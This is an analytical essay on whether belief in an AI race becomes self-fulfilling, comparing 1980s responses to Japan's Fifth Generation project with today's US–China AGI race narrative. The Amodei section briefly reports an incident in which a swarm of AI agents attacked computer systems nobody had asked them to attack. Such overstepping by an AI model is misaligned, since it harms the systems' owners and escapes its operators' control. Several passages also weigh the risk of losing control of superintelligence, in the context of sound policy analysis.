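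In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the amount by saying that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on a broad class of AI technology. In the May 1983 version, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "critical problems in defense". The core of the research stayed the same throughout: better chips, parallel computers and AI. Fear of a particular rival was therefore probably not why officials wanted it.

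Cooper later told Roland and Shiman how he had sold the programme in private meetings with members of Congress: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". He and Kahn had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind the Americans and taking the wrong approach. Cooper said he had gone there to collect material for the argument.

The warning about Japan worked because some people believed it. Battista wanted DARPA to have substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was alarmed enough to write to the heads of American computer companies. On 8 December 1983, about two weeks after the date on McCarthy's last draft, President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme.

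Roland and Shiman treat Japan as one of four forces behind the programme, along with Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's defence buildup, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. DARPA would have wanted the programme even without Japan, which fits the view that officials use threats to justify what they have already chosen. But Congress might have given it less money, so the second link, from estimate to spending, is stronger in Congress than in the Pentagon.

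In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer company Control Data, called a meeting of industry leaders in Florida, partly because of Dertouzos's warning. The meeting led to MCC, a consortium that let competing firms share the cost of long-term research. It opened in September 1983 under Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency.

Norris said the need to cooperate came mainly from "the Japanese threat". That threat was real in memory chips. Fifteen American companies had made the previous generation of chips, but only three made the latest in large numbers, and those three lost $46.5 million on them in 1982. The industry's trade association blamed Japanese competition. Clifford adds that American firms had cut back their investment in the recession of 1974–75, while Japanese firms had not.

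MCC's founders also had rivals at home. The founders' combined electronics sales were about $32 billion a year, and IBM's alone were nearly $29 billion. Neither IBM nor AT&T joined MCC. Japan was one cause of MCC, but chip sales that American firms had already lost probably mattered more than anything ICOT might build. The Fifth Generation more clearly influenced MCC's research, which concentrated on the areas Japan had chosen.

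The companies also wanted protection from antitrust law, because competitors who worked together risked heavy damages. Supporters of a change could easily point to Japan, where MITI encouraged companies to form joint research ventures. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act to protect such ventures, and cut the damages they could face by two thirds. By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered with the Department of Commerce.

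In July 1982 a British minister told Parliament that government support for fifth-generation technology was "rather fragmentary" (Hansard, 1982). He had appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to advise on what more to do. In *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, Alvey (1983) describes the committee as a response to the Japanese programme.

British AI researchers already wanted a revival. Their field had suffered since 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very negative review of it. Georghiou (2018), who helped write the programme's evaluation, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* that by 1981 a group of leading academics was ready to rehabilitate AI under the new name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

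Their enthusiasm had not been enough to get a programme on this scale. The Scientist's *Alvey provides model for collaboration* attributes this to fights between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers, which lasted until Alvey's committee reported. Japan looks more like a cause here than in DARPA's case, because the people who wanted the money had failed to get it before. But domestic interests also played a part. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked this sort of intervention, and Georghiou repeats an allegation that she was talked into it by the head of GEC, which became one of the leading participants.

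According to Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European delegations concluded from Japan's conference that Japan organised industrial research better than Europe did and might come to lead the world in computers. The European Commission responded by setting up ESPRIT, a programme that paid companies and universities in different countries to do research together.

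Treleaven was writing an appraisal of the Japanese project, so he had some reason to stress its influence. He says that most European researchers looked to the United States for technical leadership before 1981, and Europe could have decided to reduce that reliance without Japan's example. He has stronger evidence that Japan influenced the form ESPRIT took. Before the conference, companies and universities from different European countries had almost no contact, and afterwards joint research became the standard way to spend public money.

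### What the programmes achieved

ICOT built five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in ICOT's approach, judged in June of that year that ICOT had reached its technological goals. He and others had also hoped that by then logic programming would have proved superior and commercial products would be well on their way, but neither had happened. He attributed this partly to a lack of time, but mainly to ICOT having developed its applications in an artificial setting, without the people who would need to use them.

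The New York Times was harsher, reporting on 5 June 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer companies wanted (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The newspaper contrasted the fear the project had once caused with the government's decision to give the software away, even to foreigners. Shapiro saw no contrast, because sharing the results with the world had been part of the plan from the beginning. Fuchi remarked that critics who had once called the project reckless now complained that it had failed to reach such grand goals.

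Researchers still disagree about how to judge the project. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, argues that American visitors to ICOT looked for the aims of American AI research and didn't notice that the Japanese had different ones. This may explain some of the disappointment, but not why Japanese companies didn't adopt the machines.

Strategic Computing also missed its main target, machine intelligence, according to Roland and Shiman. One of its managers cut funding for expert systems because they showed so little promise, and DARPA turned instead to parallel computers for scientific calculation. The programme ended quietly in June 1993. It did produce some useful things, including a planning tool that helped the US Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990.

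The Japanese and American governments used different methods but failed at much the same task. The mistake in 1983 was mainly about how soon anyone could build a reasoning machine, and less about Japan's determination. Feigenbaum knew expert systems as well as anyone, but he overestimated what they could do in either country, and people who overestimate a technology tend to overestimate every rival working on it.

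The Alvey programme largely met its technical objectives, according to the official evaluation. But few British firms were willing or able to use the results, and GEC and Plessey, two of the largest participants, continued to lose ground. ESPRIT had a longer influence, since later European research programmes kept its way of organising projects. Companies joined and left MCC throughout its first eight years.

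### Why Japan did not answer

Americans and Europeans expected far more of the Fifth Generation project than it delivered. Those expectations partly drove the Western programmes, more clearly in Britain than at DARPA. But there is little sign that Japan enlarged its own programme in response, as it would have if the belief in a race had been self-fulfilling.

In January 1984, Clifford reported that the Fifth Generation would cost $450 million, then more than ¥100 billion. It ended up costing about ¥54 billion, roughly half that, although the estimate included money from companies and the final figure may not. The staff grew from 40 to about 100, but ICOT had planned to expand before the Western programmes began. Akarinohon puts ICOT's annual spending at less than 1 percent of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development. MITI started another programme,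 Real World Computing, only as the Fifth Generation was ending. The Fifth Generation had helped to justify Strategic Computing, which alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project.

Japan had little reason to be afraid. It was an American ally, and a better American or British computer might cost Fujitsu some sales but would not leave the country open to attack, as falling behind in a military race could. The competitors even visited one another. Hansard (1985) records that ICOT's managers toured Britain that October, after a British group led by the Alvey programme had visited them.

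Computers also have to find buyers, whereas a government can keep missiles for decades without learning whether they would work in a war, and can go on believing that it needs more. ICOT had to show results at the end of each stage, and Japanese companies could eventually judge its machines for themselves. They didn't want them, as the industry had moved in another direction since 1982. American researchers had the same experience with specialized LISP computers, which DARPA bought for them just as the field was turning to ordinary workstations.

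The commercial threat from Japan was real in memory chips. Japanese companies took over most of the market, and American production had nearly disappeared by the time Congress acted against cheap imports. Japan's success in chips made it easier to believe the warnings about its thinking machines, which turned out to be wrong.

Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, and they give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with many other programmes and companies. One could therefore argue that the warning proved false because the West responded to it in time. But they also report that some of the programme's supporters thought Japan was already on the wrong path before the United States reacted. ICOT had chosen logic programming by 1982, and its machines would have had trouble finding customers even if DARPA had spent nothing.

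## The view that the US–China AI race is being talked into existence

In the 1980s, supporters of the Western computer programmes warned that Japan might take over an industry. Many Americans now make the much larger claim that the United States and China are competing to reach the most powerful AI first, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. This AI race narrative usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

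Some researchers think the claim that the US and China are in an AI race was largely false when Americans began to make it, but could come true because they keep acting on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, set out this view in a book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction" (2026). He also wrote a history of the narrative, "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) connects the argument to older work on the security dilemma and on threat inflation, including Snyder's.

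### The argument

The critics accept that the two countries compete, and Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real and its risks genuine. The critics question whether both countries are trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first in the belief that the winner will dominate the loser for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one statement of this objection: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

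Critics also point out that the race narrative is, in a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote from Ó hÉigeartaigh, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists some of them. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

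Chinese policy has mostly aimed to spread AI through the economy, and the critics see little sign in it of a rush to build superintelligence.

Finally, Rendall and colleagues predict that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. Chinese leaders would only have to believe that the United States was now trying to dominate them.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it suggests that alarm in one country can help hawks in the other win arguments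 at home.

### How the claim spread

"When the Chips Are Down" traces how the technology industry used the narrative from 2017 to 2025 and what it wanted in return. Liu drew on the study for the Transformer article, which tracks the claim in advertisements, congressional testimony, essays and submissions to government.

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The early warnings were mostly about technological leadership in general. The stronger claim, that the two countries are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) also dates the claim to that release. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington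 around then: AGI would come soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals.

The table gives some of the article's examples.

| Year | Who cited China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal | No restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition |
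| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill that would have required safety tests |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply |
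| 2025 | OpenAI, advising the Trump administration | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data |

Some of these people stood to gain a great deal. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Robert Kahn made the same kind of comparison in 1982, putting Japan's planned spending at five times America's. Sacks described the general method to Transformer as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

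The narrative has also supported opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted China's access to advanced chips to keep it from reaching AGI first. Anthropic wants those controls tightened, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as the world running on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. Similarly, the Army, Navy and Air Force each used the radar at Sary Shagan to justify a different programme.

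This pattern fits the domestic explanation of buildups, but people who sincerely feared China could also disagree about how to beat it. Nvidia and Anthropic would probably still be arguing about chip sales even if China had announced a crash programme to build AGI.

Hashim, one of the critics, edits Transformer, whose main funder also supported CSET and RAND, two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer discloses the shared funding and named both organisations, although the funding, if anything, gave it a reason to be lenient towards them.

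### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, repeats the magazine's report that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

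The account is second-hand and rests partly on officials' memories. An official's opinion does not establish Altman's motive, and he may have believed a rumour. Whatever his motive, the episode is a clear example of threat inflation.

It is a poor example of a self-fulfilling belief, however, because the claim did not cause a government buildup. The officials checked the claim and did not believe it, and OpenAI raised its money elsewhere, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

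### The commission's proposal

Seven years later, in November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in public. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

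The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Its report ran to almost 800 pages but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, in the passages recommending a US programme. The technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that a country which leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power in its favour, and that Xi Jinping has recognised the value of leading in innovation. The first point is about the value of leading and the second is about China's general ambitions, so neither is evidence of a Chinese programme to build AGI.

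Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a different kind of reason in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone thought.

This is worst-case planning, and it is not foolish. Intelligence analysts missed most of the Soviet missile buildup of the late 1960s. Two months after the recommendation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that was much closer to the best American models than many people in Washington had expected. But R1 was evidence that a Chinese company was good at building AI, not that the Chinese government had a plan to reach AGI first.

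Kuiken's rule is also hard to test, because under it a lack of evidence for a Chinese programme is no reason to relax. McNamara at least had estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. A rule like this can justify precautions that do not alarm the rival, such as better intelligence about Chinese laboratories. It is much less suitable for justifying a public crash programme, which might cause the Chinese effort that the rule assumes.

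### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenged the case for such a programme in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted the assumptions behind a race, including that superintelligence would bring dominance, and asked what else would follow from them.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. This would require the state's military power to grow too quickly for others to catch up, and to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a rival that could still retaliate would not be at its mercy. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

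If all this is true, Chinese leaders would see an American programme as a threat to their country's existence. They could try to steal the results, and the United States would then have funded its rival's progress. If the theft failed, they would have a reason to sabotage or attack American data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, and they might gamble that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not lead to nuclear war.

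Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. China might not have realised what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close for the United States to have the comfortable lead that is supposed to give it time for safety work.

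Winning the race would bring its own problems. The sudden jump in ability that makes dominance possible also leaves very little time to learn how to control the system. If the Americans did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which is at odds with the programme's purpose of protecting democracy.

They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for Jervis's stag hunt. In their illustrative numbers, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. On these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. The threshold was one third in the earlier example of this game, and it is much higher here because racing alone is worth so little.

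The result depends heavily on the payoff of zero for holding back alone, though. Advocates of racing regard domination by a rival as a catastrophe, and so do Katzke and Futerman when they describe what states fear. If holding back alone were worth −20 and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 28 percent. The argument that cooperation is in both countries' interest would survive, but much less suspicion would be enough to defeat it.

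Another of their examples shows how much can depend on an estimate of the rival. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will therefore build it, but they would have held back if they had put the chance of China building it at 5 percent. Someone who persuaded them that the figure was 20 percent when the evidence supported 5 would have caused them to build it.

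The threat of war is the weakest part of the trap argument. Rendall and colleagues share most of the argument's conclusions but doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though a government that did so would also have no reason to race to build it. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, so the danger can't be ruled out if a rival seemed close to a decisive advantage.

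The trap also applies only to people who expect one country to gain a sudden and overwhelming lead. Someone who thinks the benefits will come gradually can still want the United States to stay ahead for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish keeping a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence.

### Whether the race is still a fiction

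The history in "When the Chips Are Down" is a good reason to give little weight to industry's warnings about China, but it isn't evidence that China is not racing.

China's relative silence is also weak evidence that it is not racing. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have, and a government with a serious secret programme might prefer to say nothing. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

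Actions are harder to hide than intentions, and Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Transformer considers this necessary for a serious state-led effort. But the American government hasn't centralised compute either, and Americans are still trying to build AGI through private companies. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money. Companies in the two countries could therefore race even if neither government had planned it.

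A further difficulty is that the critics themselves, in the passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies, "being run against each other". If so, those companies would probably be building at a similar pace even if nobody in Washington had ever mentioned China. The narrative may have helped them avoid regulation, but it would explain little of the American buildup, and the second link of the chain would be weak. Washington also hasn't always acted as if it believed in the race. It has loosened its export controls several times and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

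The critics have a stronger case about the original export controls, which officials adopted partly out of fear that China would reach AGI first. Chinese companies have to deal with the chip shortage whatever their leaders think of the race narrative.

A self-fulfilling claim also becomes less false as people act on it. *The three main doctrines* describes the race as having begun as a fiction and says it "in significant regards remains" one, which allows that some of it may already be true. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI. Chinese planners may have added this because of American talk and chip controls, or because they could see for themselves what AI could now do. By Biggs's test, the American belief was self-fulfilling only if the planners would have left this out without it.

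If the critics are right that talk of a race is creating one, their argument will become less useful in Washington as the race becomes real. In the stag hunt, a state with good enough reason to expect its rival to race should race too, even if its own earlier mistake caused the rival to start.

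## The view that the AI race is real whatever anyone forecasts

Other people think AI could bring so much money and military power that China would compete for it even if nobody in Washington had ever described AI as a race. If so, the American belief in a race is not self-fulfilling in Biggs's sense.

People who hold this view disagree about what the race is for. Some expect superintelligence soon and think whoever has it first could dominate everyone else. Others want the rest of the world to use American technology.

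### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He accepted that Chinese companies were well behind and that China's leaders had not yet grasped what AGI would mean. He expected them to mobilise once AI began to automate software engineering and companies started building trillion-dollar computing clusters. He pointed out that Google had looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

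He thought China could catch up by building faster and by stealing. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. American companies had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that China could steal them.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know what Chinese leaders intended, and that they might stifle AI with regulation. He still wanted the United States to assume that it would face an all-out Chinese effort. His assumption resembles Michael Kuiken's rule of assuming that China could surprise everyone, but it is easier to test because he said which events would prompt China to mobilise. At least one of them, the automation of software work, is well under way. His forecast will look worse the longer Beijing goes without mobilising.

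Trillion-dollar clusters fit awkwardly on his list because he was also urging the United States to build them. If they alarmed Beijing, China would be reacting to an American buildup, much as the action-reaction model predicts. Whether the American belief was self-fulfilling would then depend on whether companies would have built the clusters anyway for profit.

He also argued that a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control. He considered a treaty "fanciful", since any government that took superintelligence seriously would be tempted to break out of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

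### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants AI development to slow down, for reasons that have little to do with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he cites AI's growing ability to build its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

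Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they took those risks and still succeeded, he thinks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He was agreeing with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had said a few days earlier that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*).

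On this view, a lead over China gives the United States time to work on safety, so holding China back would give American companies more time to be careful. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the lead at six to nine months. He thought it could be about 18 months if Chinese companies stopped training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

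China's commerce ministry called the first essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead over it. Governments can pursue both at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated over missiles while building more warheads. But if the American lead is what worries Beijing, widening that lead makes an agreement harder to reach.

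Amodei's limit may also be stricter than it needs to be. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too. To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models, a nine-month American slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than nine months.

### Rivalry without a winner

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat rivalry as a fact, but they argue that if a state tried to race to dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They also want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists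 and other rogue actors.

They also see danger in racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could helpfully slow both countries down, but would probably only delay advanced AI. Deterrence would come to depend on threats of missile strikes if laboratories became hard to sabotage in other ways. A government would also have to judge how close its rival was to superintelligence before deciding to strike, so an inflated estimate could cause a war without first causing a race.

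### Whether AI's value is incentive enough

Chinese and American companies have reason to compete for customers whatever their governments believe. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that AI would soon match him at the specialised programming he loved. Other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped, he said, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). But his motives were not purely commercial, since he also said he especially didn't want Anthropic to control AGI.

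American officials who share David Sacks's goal of a world running on American technology see this commercial contest as the race. Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly argue in the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) that China is trying to spread cheap AI everywhere, not to build the best AI. They think the United States should respond by protecting its home market and embracing open-source software. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the Freeman Spogli Institute that giving models away is partly a way for China to gain market share.

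This is the best-supported version of the view, because it doesn't require AGI to be near or Beijing to have a secret plan. But it also justifies much less, since a company that loses customers this year can win them back next year, and several companies can do well at once. Such competition gives a government reasons to help its exporters, but hardly any reason to treat a six-month lead as a matter of survival. Picarsic and de La Bruyère think the stakes are far higher, because they expect the world to come to depend on Chinese platforms, which would let Beijing shape how social media feeds rank information and what surveillance systems treat as a risk. But that would require nearly everyone to use Chinese platforms for nearly everything, which is much more than a large market share.

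The military value of AI is harder to dismiss. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education and criticizes the race narrative, agrees that if China develops better drones, the United States will need drones and defences to match. That is a reason to keep up in particular weapons, and a country could do so without trying to reach superintelligence first.

### What China says, and what it might do next

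The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and the Chinese military has shown interest too. In January 2025 its newspaper ran a full-page article on how AGI could change warfare, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026). Chhabra points out that China's Politburo has held a session devoted to AI, which it did not necessarily do for other technologies that China subsidised heavily.

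A country's priorities can also change faster than outsiders notice. In 1963 American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted to reach parity in intercontinental weapons, but by 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

Critics answer that a company's ambitions are poor evidence of what it has the resources to do. The same commentary on the PLA Daily article describes Chinese laboratories that want some form of AGI but know they are severely short of resources. Mateusz, who studied the case for racing while at the research group Convergence Analysis, found in early 2025 that AI was one of the Communist Party's many priorities and the Party seemed most interested in specific applications.

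China could be hiding a programme, but that possibility fits any evidence, so it isn't by itself a reason to think China is more likely to be racing. China could also suddenly decide to race. That is a good reason to watch it closely and be ready to respond, but a weaker reason for the United States to race in advance, because an American race might prompt that decision.

### What a lead consists of

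People fear a Chinese lead in AI because they think it would become lasting power. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He says superintelligence might even defeat nuclear deterrence, by finding submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones to disable an enemy's weapons.

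Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and the coalition wanted only to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Nobody can test whether they would, and a country might behave dangerously merely because it feared its weapons were about to become useless.

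Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories or trained engineers. AI-driven drones also need minerals, assembly lines and soldiers who know how to use them. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as breaking into the other's weapons systems undetected.

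Chhabra's argument that a lead of six to nine months matters is of this more specific kind, because it is about hacking. A country with much better hacking tools could do a great deal of damage in that time. But its rival would have similar tools nine months later, so the advantage would last only if the first country had used it to do something the rival could not undo.

Mateusz also separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. The claims are that AI that gives a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States could build it soon enough, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is the best policy even after rivals react. Someone can accept the first three and still reject the last.

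### The cost of each mistake

If the United States overestimates China's ambitions, it may provoke a needless escalation, and if it underestimates them, China may catch it unprepared. Advocates of racing consider underestimating much worse, because a country can recover from wasting money but perhaps not from lasting domination.

A hypothetical example shows the force of this argument. Suppose domination by China would be a loss of 100 for the United States, and a crash programme to build superintelligence would be a loss of 10. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that China will race whatever the United States does, in which case China wins if the United States holds back and loses if it races. The expected loss is then 20 from holding back (20 percent of 100) and 10 from racing. On these numbers, the United States should race even though China probably isn't racing, and the same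 is true whenever it puts the chance above 10 percent.

The table keeps the 20 percent but changes what an American race would do.

| Effect of an American race | Cost of holding back | Cost of racing |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is certain to win | 20 | 10 |
| China still has a 30 percent chance of winning if it races | 20 | 16 |
| As in the row above, but there is also a 50 percent chance of provoking a China that would not otherwise race | 20 | 28 |
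| China has the same 30 percent chance and is not provoked, but haste adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing control of AI | 20 | 21 |

In the third row, provocation raises the chance that China races from 20 to 60 percent, so the expected loss from choosing to race is 10 plus 60 percent of 30, or 28. In the fourth, losing control is as bad as Chinese domination, which raises the expected loss from 16 in the second row to 21. Either effect makes holding back the better choice, even though domination is still ten times as bad as paying for the programme.

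Bauschard argues, plausibly, that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it was running out of time and act while it still could, for example against Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect, also plausibly, that a race would take time and money from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

Aschenbrenner could reply that 20 percent is far too low. With the provocation in the third row, racing becomes the better choice again once the chance that China will race anyway passes about 29 percent. The answer therefore depends on how likely a Chinese race is, although the comparison was supposed to show that the United States should race even if it was unsure about China.

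The numbers also favour racing because they are based on the assumption that China would certainly win if it raced and the United States held back. Even without a crash programme, the United States would still have its AI companies and their computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would reduce that advantage by only 1 to 2 percent. The estimate is rough and doesn't cover a long pause, but if it is even close to right, cutting safety work would gain the United States very little.

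Some precautions make sense whether or not China is racing. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to guard their models and algorithms much better against theft. Tighter security would take away a racing China's easiest shortcut and give a China that wasn't racing little reason to start. Export controls are a harder case because they slow a rival that is racing but look like containment to one that is not.

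## How far behind China is and what it is trying to build

In 1960 American analysts had seen only a small part of the territory where Soviet missiles might be. Chinese AI is easier to study because most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and test the models. But outsiders have much weaker evidence about what Chinese companies could build next and what Chinese leaders want.

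### How large the gap is

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates for China's 2026 models vary even more. The table draws on CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, and on an analyst who writes as scaling01. It also includes a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China.

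| Date of estimate | Chinese model | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI's own choice of benchmarks |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks |
| July | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months, or 4 in hacking | CAISI's benchmarks |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | Epoch AI's index |
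| November | Zhipu's newest model | About 5 months in hacking | An American developer's tests |

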